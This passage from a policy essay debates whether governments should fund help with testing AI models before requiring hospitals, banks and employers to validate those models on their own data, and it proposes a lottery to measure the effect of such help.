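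Banks and employers have more reason than hospitals to keep their tests private. A bank's loan records could reveal its strategy to competitors, and an employer may fear that rejected applicants will use a shared result in court. Outside experts who work within each organization would probably suit them better than a shared laboratory.

### Should help or a duty come first?

Gulamali and colleagues want governments to fund help before they require local validation. They argue that if the requirement comes first, poorly resourced hospitals won't be able to assess AI tools and so won't be able to use them. Some of them work for Duke, Mayo Clinic, Epic and the law firm DLA Piper, which could receive funding as hubs, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

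The opposing view is that organizations will not use shared help unless they have a duty to test. Galdon Clavell and Magaard similarly argue that demand for audits creates auditors.

North Country's experience supports providing help before imposing a legal duty to test, because such a duty would not have replaced its chief information officer or prepared its data. The lower rate of testing at independent hospitals also supports this order.

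A duty to test would shut poor hospitals out of AI only if it applied to everyone in the same way. A law could start with large health systems and with models that affect treatment, and let small clinics have a hub's staff run their tests. Bank supervisors expected less of small banks for similar reasons. A clinic that couldn't use a model might miss out on a useful note-writing tool, but it could be better off without a sepsis model that raises a dozen false alarms for each real case.

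Evidence is mixed on whether organizations use help with testing when nothing requires them to. No law required hospitals to use CHAI's laboratories, which never found a clear customer. Independent hospitals reported no increase in testing in the year that Epic released its free software. But the partnership filled its five places through competitive applications, so some organizations do want help that nobody forces them to take. They applied for help with adopting AI, though, and the help with testing came as part of it.

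A lack of skills is a poor reason to delay requiring large health systems to test models on their own data. Most hospitals that don't report testing belong to systems, and many of those systems can share specialists. But New York City's law shows that a testing requirement with loose standards may produce little local testing.

The record-software program doesn't support putting help first either. It offered help and payments at about the same time, and in 2015 Medicare began paying less to providers that had not made adequate use of electronic records. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* proposes a similar combination for AI, with mandatory monitoring and support suited to each hospital's size. It probably makes most sense to require tests from large hospital systems now, while paying for help at small ones, and to extend the requirement once that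 help is available.

A funder could choose among qualified applicants by lottery to measure how much the help achieves. A year later, researchers could compare how many models the winners and losers had tested on their own patients, and how often a result had changed a decision. Gulamali and colleagues want future programs to measure safe and effective use, not just adoption. Running the lottery both in a state that requires tests and in one that doesn't would give a first indication of whether the help works without a requirement, although the two states would also differ in other ways.
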